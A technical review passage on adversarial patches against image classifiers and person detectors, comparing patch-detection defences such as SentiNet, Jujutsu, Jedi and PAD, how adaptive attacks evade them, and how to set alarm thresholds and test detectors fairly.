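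The adaptive attack tested against Saliuitl again combined hiding people with evading patch detection, using single patches on INRIA. It lowered both detection and recovery, but the attack also became much less effective. It didn't target the repair stage. An attacker who doesn't mind raising an alarm could instead make a patch whose most active spots lie away from the pixels that do the damage, and the published test doesn't show how well Saliuitl would work against such a patch.

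The running times of SpaNN and Saliuitl grow roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds and don't depend on the number of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten thresholds for SpaNN to balance speed and accuracy. Saliuitl can become slower than Object Seeker if it uses many more thresholds.

### Tracing a hiding patch without a false label

A hiding attack leaves no false label for SentiNet or Jujutsu to make a saliency map from. *We Can Always Catch You* gets around this by making a Grad-CAM map for the class the attacker wants to hide, even though the object detector has found no one.

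The method protects YOLO, which gives each possible box an objectness score and a probability for each class. YOLO reports a person only if the product of the objectness score and the probability for "person" is high enough. The patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* lowers the objectness score. The researchers expected the patch's pixels to lower the probability for "person" as well, but found that they often contributed more to that probability than the rest of the image did. A patch made to hide a dog had the same effect on the probability for "dog".

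The way an attacker optimises the patch helps explain this. For 50.3% of patch pixels, the change that lowered the objectness score raised the Grad-CAM score, compared with only 7.93% of ordinary pixels. Lowering objectness therefore tends to make the patch more visible on the map. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that the patch may resemble phantom people in front of the real person.

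Their defence turns the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores grey and runs YOLO again. This takes about 85 milliseconds and does not flag the image as attacked. YOLO then missed the person in only four of 50 attacked images. In one example, masking less than 10% of the pixels did not stop the patch, and masking more than 30% covered too much of the person.

On a clean image, the highest scores are likely to lie on the person. The defence relies on YOLO recognising someone from a small visible part, so it could harm the detection of distant pedestrians more, because the grey may cover them entirely.

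When the researchers adjusted the 50 patches to lower their Grad-CAM scores, 28 (56%) evaded the defence. They changed a pixel only if the change didn't make the patch worse at hiding the person, or if it affected the Grad-CAM score at least three times as strongly as it affected hiding. They also started from finished patches. Optimising new ones against the defence from the beginning might work better, so an attacker could probably exceed 56%.

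A transplant test for hiding patches would need to paste the patch onto people in hold-out images. Almost anything pasted there might hide the person, so the test would also need a control such as SentiNet's inert pattern.

The researchers' own alternative checks whether a detected person disappears as more of the image is revealed. It divides the image into 19 × 19 blocks, starts from the block with the highest "person" probability, and gradually enlarges the visible region, running YOLO at each step. Once YOLO finds a person, the region grows towards blocks with high entropy, where a patch is more likely to be. If the person then disappears, the program raises an alarm, because seeing more of a clean image shouldn't make a person harder to find.

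This method caught 48 of the 50 original attacks and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones. It also caught all 20 attacks in a separate set of printed T-shirt images. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean images, though the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers didn't optimise any patches against the method. An attacker might succeed with a patch that covers most of the recognisable parts of the body, since YOLO would then have little chance of finding the person in a smaller region. At about 1.5 seconds per image, the method is too slow to run on every frame of a live video, so the researchers suggest sampling frames.

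## How easily each trace can be removed from a patch

A trace is most useful to a defender if a patch can't work without it. Some of the traces described so far may just be by-products of how people happened to make patches, and an attacker could easily remove those. Researchers can investigate this with evasion tests, in which they try to make a patch that works without the trace. One such patch proves that the attack doesn't need the trace, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

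### Steep gradients and fine detail

Attackers who print their patches were already reducing steep gradients before they had a detector to evade, so the noise in early patches looks like a by-product. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) strengthens the usual total variation penalty by comparing each pixel with all eight neighbours instead of two.

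The ordinary penalty often leaves enough contrast for LGS to find the patch, but attackers who optimise against a detector can go further. Chiang and colleagues reduced accuracy with LGS to 14% using 42-pixel patches, and Arvinte and colleagues got past both the classifier and their own residual detector in 32% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues, comparing LGS with ASD, also attacked LGS by computing gradients through the defended model. Against AdvPatch, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 24.76 with LGS and 36.99 with no defence. Optimisation had apparently produced a patch that did more damage because of the smoothing step, as it had with some of the patches in the optical-flow tests.

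### An attack that gains from low frequencies

Lei and colleagues wanted to hide people who look small in the frame. Their attack shrinks the patch to fit each person, which removes fine detail first. If their 950-pixel-wide patch shrinks to 50 pixels wide, each pixel has to represent a 19 × 19 area of the original. They therefore added a module that represents the patch as a sum of waves and learns how much weight to give each one, so that the attack relies more on long waves.

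The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv3 missed. "Large" people are taller than 60% of the image height, and "small" people are shorter than 30%. The original method comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*.

| Patch | All | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 19.26 | 13.61 | 20.69 |
| Original method | 91.12 | 96.98 | 92.52 | 83.03 |
| Frequency weighting in the first seven rounds of training | 93.68 | 96.75 | 96.41 | 87.21 |
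| Frequency weighting throughout training | 88.02 | 94.29 | 90.88 | 77.70 |

Early weighting helped with small and medium people but made almost no difference with large ones, as expected if it helps the patch survive being shrunk. The overall gain was also between 2 and 3 points on two other detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv4. These gains are small, and the stronger smoothness penalty may account for part of them. Either way, pushing the patch towards smoother content did not weaken the attack.

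Frequency weighting throughout training did weaken the patch, which hid fewer people than the original method's. Lei and colleagues attribute this to excessive suppression late in training. Even so, YOLOv3 missed 88% of people, so an attacker who had to accept this loss would still have a strong patch.

The researchers also report that JPEG compression lowered the success rate of their patch by 5.65 points and that of the original patch by 7.63. This result needs checking, because all four success rates given for the compressed patch are within 0.01 points of those in the last row of the table. One set may be a copying error.

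The attack is weaker evidence that a patch can evade patch detectors, because Lei and colleagues measured how well the patch hides people and didn't check whether a patch detector would find it. A pattern that is low-frequency in the design can also become high-frequency in the photograph. A stripe 38 pixels wide on the 950-pixel patch is only 2 pixels wide when the patch shrinks to 50 pixels, which is narrow enough for LGS or the finest levels of ASD to respond to.

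### What a natural appearance costs

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, looked for hiding patches among the pictures that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce, such as pictures of dogs. A GAN turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They searched over those numbers instead of individual pixels, and limited how far the search could stray from typical pictures. In a survey of 24 people, 16 called one of the resulting patches natural, while only two said the same of a patch made by the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*.

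The next table gives average precision on INRIA, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. Hu and colleagues counted each object detector's output on clean images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100 by definition. The last column compares how far the two adversarial patches lower the score below the random-noise result.

| Object detector | Random noise | Unconstrained patch | Naturalistic patch | Share of the extra damage kept |
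|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 75.03 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 86% |
| YOLOv3 | 73.75 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 76% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 78.91 | 8.74 | 10.02 | 98% |
| YOLOv4 | 76.71 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 85% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.74 | 3.25 | 8.67 | 93% |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.00 | 39.41 | 42.47 | 91% |

The naturalistic patches kept most of their strength, but they were weaker than the unconstrained patch on all six object detectors. Hu and colleagues made a separate naturalistic patch for each detector, whereas the unconstrained column shows results for a single patch trained on one version of YOLO. Making an unconstrained patch for each detector would probably have widened the gap.

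Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look more natural inevitably weakens it to some extent. They reason that object detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what detectors already ignore. They made five patches with different limits on the search and asked ten people to rank how natural they looked. The less natural a patch looked, the better it hid people from the detector. This shows a trade-off within one generator, but a better generator could produce stronger patches at the same level of realism.

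The review *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) cites a possible counterexample, in which flower-like patches from an attack called TnT reportedly had up to three times the success rate of LaVAN on the same images. But LaVAN was built for very small patches, usually fitted to one image, so the difference may have little to do with how natural the flowers look.

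The naturalistic patches still reduced detection after they were printed. Hu and colleagues filmed a person in a shirt printed with a patch next to someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the person in the patched shirt only 24% to 38% of the time indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors.

The patch also worked when blurred. Blur raised average precision on YOLOv4-tiny only from 8.67 to 12.92, so the attack evidently didn't depend on the detail that blur removed. Combining blur with rotations, shifts, creases and occlusion weakened the attack much more, raising average precision to 63.37. Training a patch on all these changes lowered that only to 60.44. Hu and colleagues suspect that the generator's range of pictures was too narrow to contain a patch robust to all of them. Without the same test on an unconstrained patch, it is hard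 to tell how much of the lost effectiveness comes from requiring the patch to look natural.

A "naturalistic" patch looks natural to people but can still contain traces. A picture of a dog, for example, can include fur with steep gradients and high entropy. The generator restricts the patch to plausible pictures, and only the usual smoothness penalty discourages steep gradients. A detector that measures fine detail may therefore find a naturalistic patch that a person would overlook.

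### The 2025 evaluation

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these defences so far. They used 13 attacks to make 94 kinds of patch for 11 object detectors, then applied the patches to photographs from the INRIA and COCO datasets to get 94,000 images. They tested nine defences without guarantees and two certified ones, whose guarantees hold only under stated limits on the patch. Every patch was universal and made with full knowledge of the object detector. In a separate test, the attacker also knew the defence.

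The adaptive attacks easily bypassed LGS and SAC (a network trained to mark the outline of patches). PAD was largely unaffected, and Jedi and Zmask (which looks for excessive activity inside the model) were relatively robust.

Zheng and colleagues credit PAD's resistance partly to the Segment Anything Model, which is so complex that an attacker has difficulty optimising through it. This makes the search for an attack harder, but Athalye and colleagues had already shown that attackers can often get around such obstacles. PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image in these tests. An attack that ran the whole defence at each of 1,000 steps would take more than eight hours per image, so using a faster approximation of PAD might change the result. PAD also did worse than many other defences on printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches.

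For Jedi and Zmask, Zheng and colleagues argue that lowering entropy or internal activity weakens the patch itself. If that is right, a better optimiser wouldn't help the attacker. The designers of Jedi found the same pattern, with the attack's success rate falling from 64% to 8% for a low-entropy patch. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less favourable. It gives average precision for Faster R-CNN when the attacker knows about Jedi:

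| Attack | No defence | Jedi |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 36.99 | 64.40 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 27.36 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 2.30 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Jedi helped against the patches but did almost nothing against patterns that cover whole garments. High entropy may therefore matter more when the attacker has little area to work with. But Jedi's autoencoder learned to complete masks for patches, which could also explain its failure on clothing. Zhang and colleagues may also have overestimated Jedi's protection against patches, because they used BPDA with the identity function, which poorly approximates a defence that replaces the patch.

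### Why defences miss naturalistic patches

Earlier researchers often said that detectors miss naturalistic patches because the patches' high-frequency content blends in with the background. Zheng and colleagues instead blame unfamiliar data. Their evidence includes two naturalistic attacks, GNAP from Hu and colleagues and DM-NAP from Lin, Chu and colleagues' *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023). Lin, Chu and colleagues say that earlier methods needed laborious tuning to make a patch both stealthy and effective. They use a diffusion model to generate the patch.

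The table gives average precision for four of the six defences compared. T-SEA makes patches meant to work across object detectors, and TC-EGA is the method that generates AdvTexture. NAPGuard is a trained patch detector, and NutNet uses a generative model to find content that doesn't fit ordinary images.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
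| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 58.75 | 68.20 | 72.78 | 80.16 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

The defences improved the score much less against the two naturalistic attacks, but those attacks also lowered it far less without a defence. With a defence in place, the score was still higher under the naturalistic patches than under any of the other three attacks in seven of eight cases, so evading the defence gained the attacker little in this test.

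SAC's masks and the true patches overlapped by 20.92% for AdvPatch but by only 0.07% for GNAP, so SAC almost never found the GNAP patches. PAD, which needs no training on patches, had a slightly higher overlap for GNAP (25.45%) than for AdvPatch (21.35%). This fits the explanation that defences trained on patches miss kinds they weren't trained on.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the kinds of patch using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the difference between the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. The non-naturalistic patches were close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were further away. The researchers then retrained three defences on their own, more varied collection. Average precision with NAPGuard rose from 71.37 to 85.71 against DM-NAP and from 78.96 to 85.42 against GNAP.

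Retraining added 15.09 points on average across all three defences and seven attacks. SAC's score against the AdvCloak patch rose from 4.17 to 71.29, and this one result raised the average considerably. AdvCloak wasn't in the training collection, so variety in that collection evidently helped with unfamiliar ordinary patches too.

The case for unfamiliar data is convincing for trained defences, but the question remains open for detectors of fine detail, because none of the six defences in the naturalistic comparison measures image gradients or local entropy. If naturalistic patches really have about as much high-frequency content as others, as Zheng and colleagues found, looking natural doesn't remove the trace. Whether a detector can use it depends on how much similar detail the background contains.

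### Influence on the model

An attacker can't optimise away the influence of a patch that changes the model's answer. Suppose the model classifies the clean image x correctly and the patched image x′ wrongly. The formula for a patched image changes only the pixels under the mask, so putting the original pixels back restores the correct answer.

But a defender doesn't have the original pixels and has to estimate where the influence comes from. Chou and colleagues argued that a universal patch can't evade Grad-CAM without losing its effect, and they found patches that both evaded it and kept their effect only about 10% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attack's success rate fell to 4.9% when the attack had to evade Jujutsu's saliency map. Both arguments depend on the map showing the real influence reasonably well.

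Subramanya and colleagues designed their attack partly to test that assumption. They changed the image only inside the patch, so they knew the cause of each wrong answer was there. A map that highlighted other parts of the image was therefore incorrect.

Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM weakened the attack least when the attacker didn't care which wrong answer the classifier gave. On 50,000 ImageNet images, an ordinary untargeted patch received 50.87% of the map for the class the classifier predicted. A hidden one received 2.61%, less than a third of its share of the image area. Only 0.06% of predictions stayed the same with the ordinary patch and 0.05% with the hidden one, so hiding the patch did not measurably weaken the attack. Results were similar for image-specific, targeted patches against the classifier trained to produce better Grad-CAM maps. Hiding the patch cut its share of the map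 from 37.90% to 3.2%, while the success rate stayed at about 94%.

A simplified example shows how a Grad-CAM map can miss the cause of a prediction. Suppose the score for "toaster" is 10 times the activation of a chrome pattern, but levels off once the activation reaches 5. A patch raises the activation from 0 to 8, so the score rises from 0 to 50. At 8, a slight change in the activation doesn't affect the score, so the derivative is zero and Grad-CAM gives the pattern no weight, even though removing the patch would return the score to 0. Real networks are more complicated, but Grad-CAM still measures the effect of a slight change rather than the effect of removing the whole region, which is what a defender wants to know.

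Covering part of the image and rerunning the model comes closer to measuring real influence, and the sliding-square map still showed patches hidden from Grad-CAM. This is still only an estimate, because most of the patch remains visible at each position of the square. The original version of the method uses an 11 × 11 square, which covers 3% of a 64 × 64 patch.

Covering the whole patch avoids this problem, but when an image contains two patches, covering only one may not change the model's output, as with Themis. Covering the main object in a clean image also changes the output, so a region's influence on the output isn't enough to distinguish a patch from an ordinary object.

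The ability to change the model's prediction on other images is more specific to patches, but an attacker needs it only to reuse the patch. Karmon and colleagues' image-specific patches were very effective without it. Even a reusable patch may be able to stay hidden in the saliency map used to choose which region to transplant, since Subramanya and colleagues hid universal patches from Grad-CAM.

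### Looking for several traces at once

A defender can combine detectors by raising an alarm when any of them responds, or only when all of them do. Suppose one detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of clean images, another catches 80% and wrongly flags 4%, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, the pair catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 6.9% of clean images. If both must respond, the pair catches 72% and wrongly flags 0.12%.

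Requiring several traces before reporting a patch reduces false alarms, but it makes evasion easier for an adaptive attacker, who only has to remove the easiest one. Accepting any one trace as sufficient forces the attacker to remove them all, but it causes more false alarms.

*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) presents a defence for traffic signs that locates patches by both their mismatched appearance and a sign of their influence on the model. A shared network extracts features from the image and passes them to two branches. One branch learns to detect edges where the patch doesn't match its surroundings, because an ordinary edge filter like the one in LGS marks every edge in the image. The other detects regions with abnormally large values in the deeper feature maps. The defence combines the results into a mask, and another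 part of the network fills the masked area using the surrounding pixels. Training compares the repaired image with the original both pixel by pixel and in the deeper feature maps.

Chen and Wei report an average accuracy gain of 57% over no defence, compared with 37% for the best earlier defences. The gain shows that the complete system works well on existing attacks, but it doesn't measure how much pairing the traces contributes or how hard it would be to evade both branches. The abnormal values come from the defence's own network, so they again only estimate the patch's influence on the model under attack. An attacker might find a patch that strongly affects one network but not the other.

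Combining traces is most likely to hinder an attacker if removing one makes another harder to remove. Pairing a saliency map with a test for fine detail looks promising, since the patch would have to be smooth and also avoid showing up in the saliency map. However, the tests described here don't measure how much less effective a patch becomes when it does both.

The best evidence of this kind comes from combining a trace-based defence with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that low-contrast patches could evade ASD on an ordinary object detector but did little harm to an adversarially trained one. Patches optimised against the adversarially trained detector had stronger detail than ordinary image regions at all six levels measured, not only the finest five. Removing a trace can therefore weaken an attack much more on one model than on another.

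The table sets out what removing each trace appears to cost.

| Trace | Does the attack need it? | Best evidence on the cost of removal | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep image gradients | No | LGS left 14% accuracy against adaptive 42-pixel patches; average precision was lower with LGS than without it in the test by Zhang and colleagues | Strong: separate teams broke LGS on different tasks |
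| High-frequency content | Apparently not on ordinary models | Favouring low frequencies raised success from 91.12% to 93.68% for Lei and colleagues; suppressing too much lowered it to 88.02% | Moderate: small differences, and no test against a patch detector |
| High local entropy | Perhaps for small patches, but not for whole garments | Success fell from 64% to 8% in the test by Jedi's designers | Weak to moderate: a crude search, and a poor gradient approximation in the later test |
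| Mismatch with surroundings | Unclear for content; no for compression history, which printing can equalise | PAD stayed largely effective in the adaptive test by Zheng and colleagues | Weak: PAD is slow and hard to optimise through |
| Unnatural appearance | No, though removing it weakens the patch | Naturalistic patches kept 76% to 98% of the extra damage for Hu and colleagues | Moderate: six object detectors, but an uneven comparison |
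| High share of a Grad-CAM map | No | Hiding an untargeted patch cost nothing measurable for Subramanya and colleagues | Strong for digital patches in a fixed place; weak for printed ones |
| Real influence on the output | Yes, though several patches can share it | Restoring the original pixels always restores the original answer | Certain in principle, but defenders can only estimate it |
| Effect on other images | Only if the attacker wants to reuse the patch | Image-specific patches removed the original prediction in 98% of trials but failed on new pictures | Strong for digital attacks on a known image |

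## Setting the alarm threshold and testing a detector before use

No single trace in that table covers every attack, so choosing a detector starts with deciding which attacks it has to catch.

### Choosing a detector for the likely attacks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend writing down a threat model before any test. Without one, no experiment could contradict a claim that a detector is secure. For patches, the threat model should say whether the attacker wants to hide an object or change a label, and whether one patch has to work on many images. It should also give the largest likely patch size, the number of patches, and whether the attacker prints them or edits files, since uploading another file takes far less effort than putting up another poster.

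The same guidance assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't count on keeping an algorithm secret. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The hold-out images for a transplant test are easy to replace, since the defender can draw new ones at random. But an attacker can collect similar images, so a fair test gives the attacker a separate set of them. A fixed threshold is a poor secret, because anyone who can see the alarms can estimate it by submitting slightly different images.

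The next step is to choose a trace that the expected patches have to carry, or at least usually do.

| Attack to stop | Trace to look for | Detectors to consider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch that causes one false label on many images | Effect on other images | SentiNet, Jujutsu | The saliency map may miss the patch |
| Patch made for one uploaded file | Activity inside the model | SpaNN, Saliuitl | Each model needs its own training |
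| Patch that hides an object | Mismatch with the surroundings, activity inside the model | PAD, SpaNN, Saliuitl | Posters and signs can also look out of place |
| Several patches at once | Activity inside the model | SpaNN, Saliuitl | Little testing against adaptive attackers |
| Clothing covered in an adversarial pattern | Detail at several scales | ASD with adversarial training | Gradual changes in brightness |

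The effect on other images is the only one of these traces that a reusable patch must have. The adaptive test described below therefore matters more for detectors in the other rows.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The simplest way to set the threshold is to run the detector on clean images from the camera it will protect. With 20,000 images and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the 20th highest score. Another 20,000 images could easily have between 11 and 29 scores above that threshold, so the true rate may be between about 0.05% and 0.15%. A second set of clean images gives a fairer measurement of the false positive rate, because chance features of the first set influenced the threshold.

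Both sets should include signs, foliage and posters in the same proportions as the camera's usual images. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 40% of images with a poster and 0.5% of the rest. If posters appear in 1% of images, the false positive rate is 0.9%. In a railway station where they appear in 20% of images, the rate is 8.4%. A separate collection of difficult scenes helps show what causes false alarms, but setting the threshold on that collection alone would make the detector miss more patches than necessary.

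A threshold from a paper is at best a starting point. With the same settings, Jujutsu's false positive rate ranged from 0% on faces to 9.18% on objects. Byrd Victorica and colleagues say a main shortcoming of earlier detectors is that their best thresholds depend on the data, the model or the attack.

After setting the threshold, the tester measures the detection rate on patched images from the same camera. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting a full ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs, to show how many clean inputs each threshold would wrongly reject. If attacks are rare, only the far left of the curve matters, where the false positive rate is well below 1%. A detector can have a large area under the whole curve and still catch few patches at such low rates.

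### How many alarms will be real

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Averaged over the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used, Jujutsu detected 95.93% of attacks before its inpainting check, with a false positive rate of 3.33%. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 contains a patch. A million images then include 100 attacked ones and 999,900 clean ones, which gives

true alarms = 100 × 0.9593 ≈ 96

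false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0333 ≈ 33,300

Only 1 alarm in about 348 is real. If a guard spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes about 278 hours.

The inpainting check cancels many of these, and the number depends on how much of the suspicious box Jujutsu masks. The table shows the results of applying the average rates for three masking settings to the same million images.

| Jujutsu setting | Attacks detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
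|---|---|---|---|
| No inpainting check | 96 | 33,300 | 1 in 348 |
| Check with the whole box masked | 96 | 7,100 | 1 in 75 |
| Check with half the box masked | 92 | 4,150 | 1 in 46 |
| Check with a quarter of the box masked | 38 | 1,200 | 1 in 33 |

With the whole box masked, the detection rate falls only to 95.86%. Masking half removes another 2,950 false alarms but misses four more attacks. The last setting has the highest share of real alarms, but it is the worst choice for most purposes because it misses 62 out of 100 attacks.

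For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0096%, or one false alarm in 10,400 clean images. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes about 31,000 separate clean images with no false alarms, whereas the main test of SentiNet on ImageNet used 400 clean images.

These results also depend heavily on the assumed attack rate. If 1 image in 100 contained a patch, about 1 alarm in 4 would be real even without the inpainting check. Attacks may come in bursts, so a camera could produce only false alarms for months and then several real ones in a day.

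### Voting over video frames

A video gives a detector several chances to examine the same scene. SentiNet flagged 9.8% of the clean frames in the banana video, and Chou and colleagues removed these errors with a majority vote over ten frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of exactly k false alarms in ten clean frames would be

C(10, k) × 0.098^k × 0.902^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from ten. Adding up the results for k = 6 to k = 10 gives 0.00013, or about one group in 7,600. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces three groups per second, so even this would mean a false alarm about every 42 minutes.

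In practice the errors aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. Suppose a shop sign is in view 10% of the time. The detector flags 90% of the frames that show the sign and 0.9% of the others, so it still flags 9.8% of frames overall. But almost every group of frames with the sign in view now produces a false alarm, which means about one group in ten does, or 760 times the rate calculated for independent errors.

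The banana video is too short to show how serious this problem is. Its 610 clean frames make 61 groups of ten. Even if those groups were independent, no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5% per group.

To measure the real false-alarm rate, a tester can record clean video from the actual camera over many days, in different light and weather, then run the complete detector, including the vote, and count false alarms per day. Uncertainty is better judged by day than by frame, because one new sign or one sunny afternoon can cause thousands of related errors. Thirty days without a false alarm would put the rate below about one every ten days, with 95% confidence, provided future days are similar.

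Missed attacks are correlated in the same way. A patch that evades the detector in one frame will probably evade it in the next, so each separate approach to the camera should count as one trial. Spacing the frames further apart makes their errors less correlated but delays the alarm. At SentiNet's quoted speed of 2.5 seconds per image, a vote over ten frames takes 25 seconds.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

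Carlini and colleagues see very limited use in testing a defence against attackers who ignore it. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the later paper by Tramèr and colleagues as a set of guidelines for attacking any new defence before release. But Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a particular attack. The tester has to work out why this detector might fail and design an attack that exploits that weakness.

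An attack succeeds only if it fools the model and evades the detector on the same image. If a patch fools the model on half the images and evades the detector on half, it could do both on anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. Byrd Victorica and colleagues plot the two rates separately for SpaNN's adaptive test, so their curves don't show how often a patch did both.

Adding the detector's score to the attacker's usual loss is a reasonable start, but a lower total doesn't always mean a better attack. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, lowering the score from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't help the attacker and may weaken the patch's effect on the model.

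Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake in the evaluation of a detector that had a separate network for each class. The original attack targeted the networks for all the wrong classes, although only the network for the predicted class could reject the image. Their attack chose a target class, fooled the classifier by a small margin and then targeted only that class's network. At a false positive rate of 5%, this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

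The attacker also needs a usable gradient from every step of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues caution that BPDA is suitable only for steps that are already almost differentiable. A tester can check an approximation by changing a few patch pixels slightly and comparing the real change in the score with the predicted one. The tester can also run an attack that uses only the system's outputs. Carlini and colleagues say such an attack should almost always do worse than a gradient-based one, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

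If a detector has random steps, an attack used to test it needs to average its gradient over repeated random draws. Jujutsu, for example, draws its hold-out images at random and adds random noise when it makes a saliency map. Tramèr and colleagues used this averaging against ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone reduced one version of ME-Net to 35% accuracy, and also averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at every attack step reduced it to 15%. Averaging the finished patches from several failed attacks doesn't have the same effect, because none of those attacks had a reliable gradient to follow.

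Some defences, such as Jujutsu, are too slow to attack in full. Tramèr and colleagues suggest looking for one component whose failure would defeat the whole defence. With Jujutsu, a tester could try only to move the highest point of the saliency map away from the patch.

The test should also cover many positions and starting points. In the test by Arvinte and colleagues, letting the attacker choose among 40 of the 676 possible positions nearly tripled the success rate. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starts have worked well in earlier research. They also recommend taking the worst result for each image rather than the average for each attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 of a set of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60 images safe, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 30.

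The test needs different kinds of attack, because several versions of the same noisy patch mostly test the same weakness. For the detectors described here, a sensible set includes patches optimized with a strong smoothness penalty, low-contrast patches, and naturalistic patches from a generator. A tester who expects printed attacks should also print the best patches and film them.

### Checking that the attack itself works

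Testers learn little about a detector from a failed attack if the attack was faulty. Carlini and colleagues list several checks for faulty attacks, and most of them also apply to patch attacks.

Raising the attacker's limits should never lower the success rate, since an attacker allowed a 60-pixel patch can still use a 50-pixel one. If the rate does fall, the search is failing to find patches that work. The tester should also keep doubling the number of search steps until the success rate stops rising.

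An attacker whose patch covers the whole image could replace the scene with an ordinary photograph of the target class, which would fool the model and cause an alarm only as often as clean images do. If an attack can't come close to this result with a patch that large, the attack is faulty.

An adaptive attack should also succeed clearly more often than one that ignores the defence. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the Mixup Inference defence, which blends each image with others, because its accuracy fell only from 63.4% under an ordinary attack to about 57% under its designers' adaptive attack. When they included the blending in the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the undefended model's 42.5%.

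Finally, the tester can run the attack on a detector with a deliberate flaw, such as one that ignores the left half of every image. An attack that can't exploit this flaw is unlikely to exploit a subtler one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) is about the reliability of such tests.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a detector is secure. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy everything on their list, and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one item.

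### Why detection rates from different papers don't compare

SentiNet's detection rate was 98.5% in its designers' test and 73.04% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Both figures could be correct, because Chen and colleagues used much smaller patches and a different classifier.

SentiNet's 98.5% detection rate also leaves out the 62 patched images that failed to fool the classifier. If SentiNet missed all of those, its detection rate over all 400 patched images would be 83%. Whether failed attacks are counted matters even more for Jedi-detect, which does little better than guessing on them.

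Similar figures can also measure different things. Jedi's designers report 87.20% on ImageNet, which is the share of patches that Jedi's mask overlapped closely enough. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report 89.07% for Jedi-detect, also on ImageNet, but their figure is the share of correct decisions on a set in which half the images were clean.

A fair comparison runs the detectors on the same images and patches, with each detector's threshold set to give the same false positive rate. The adaptive attacks should differ between detectors, because each attack has to be tailored to the detector it targets.

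### Finding the patch and restoring the answer

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, masking a toaster patch changed the classifier's label from "toaster" to "monitor". The classifier produced the correct label, "drumstick", only after a generative network had filled in the masked area.

This happens often enough to affect the averages. On ImageNet, Jujutsu's robust accuracy was about 19 points below its detection rate, although the classifier had labelled all the original images correctly. On CelebA's faces, masking the whole box gave a detection rate of 87.79% with or without inpainting. Robust accuracy was 64.56% with inpainting and 48.12% without, so the difference came entirely from what replaced the patch.

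Masking more of the image can lower robust accuracy. In the video of the phone with a printed patch, Jujutsu detected the same share of attacks whether it masked half of the box or all of it. But robust accuracy fell from 95.32% with half masked to 81.87% with all of it masked, because the network had to fill in more of the image.

A tester can separate errors in finding the patch from errors in repairing the image by giving the repair step the patch's true outline, as Hayes did with digital watermarking. If the model still answers wrongly, finding the patch more accurately won't help. Covering the same area of the clean image with plain grey shows whether the patch was hiding something the model needed. If it was, raising an alarm may be the best the system can do.

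### A checklist for reading a detector paper

- **Attack:** Does the paper state the purpose, size, number and position of the patches, and whether they are universal or image-specific?
- **Pixel values:** Did the attacker keep every pixel within the legal range, and did anyone print and photograph the patches?
- **Detection:** Does "detected" mean that the system raised an alarm, or that its mask overlapped the patch? By how much?
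- **Failed attacks:** Does the detection rate include patches that didn't fool the model?
- **Clean images:** How many separate scenes did the researchers use, and did any contain signs, foliage, posters or crowds?
- **Threshold:** Did the researchers fix it before the test, or did they choose the best one afterwards?
- **False alarms:** At the expected frequency of attacks, how many false alarms would the detector raise for each real one?
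- **Video:** Do the results count separate scenes, or many similar frames of one scene?
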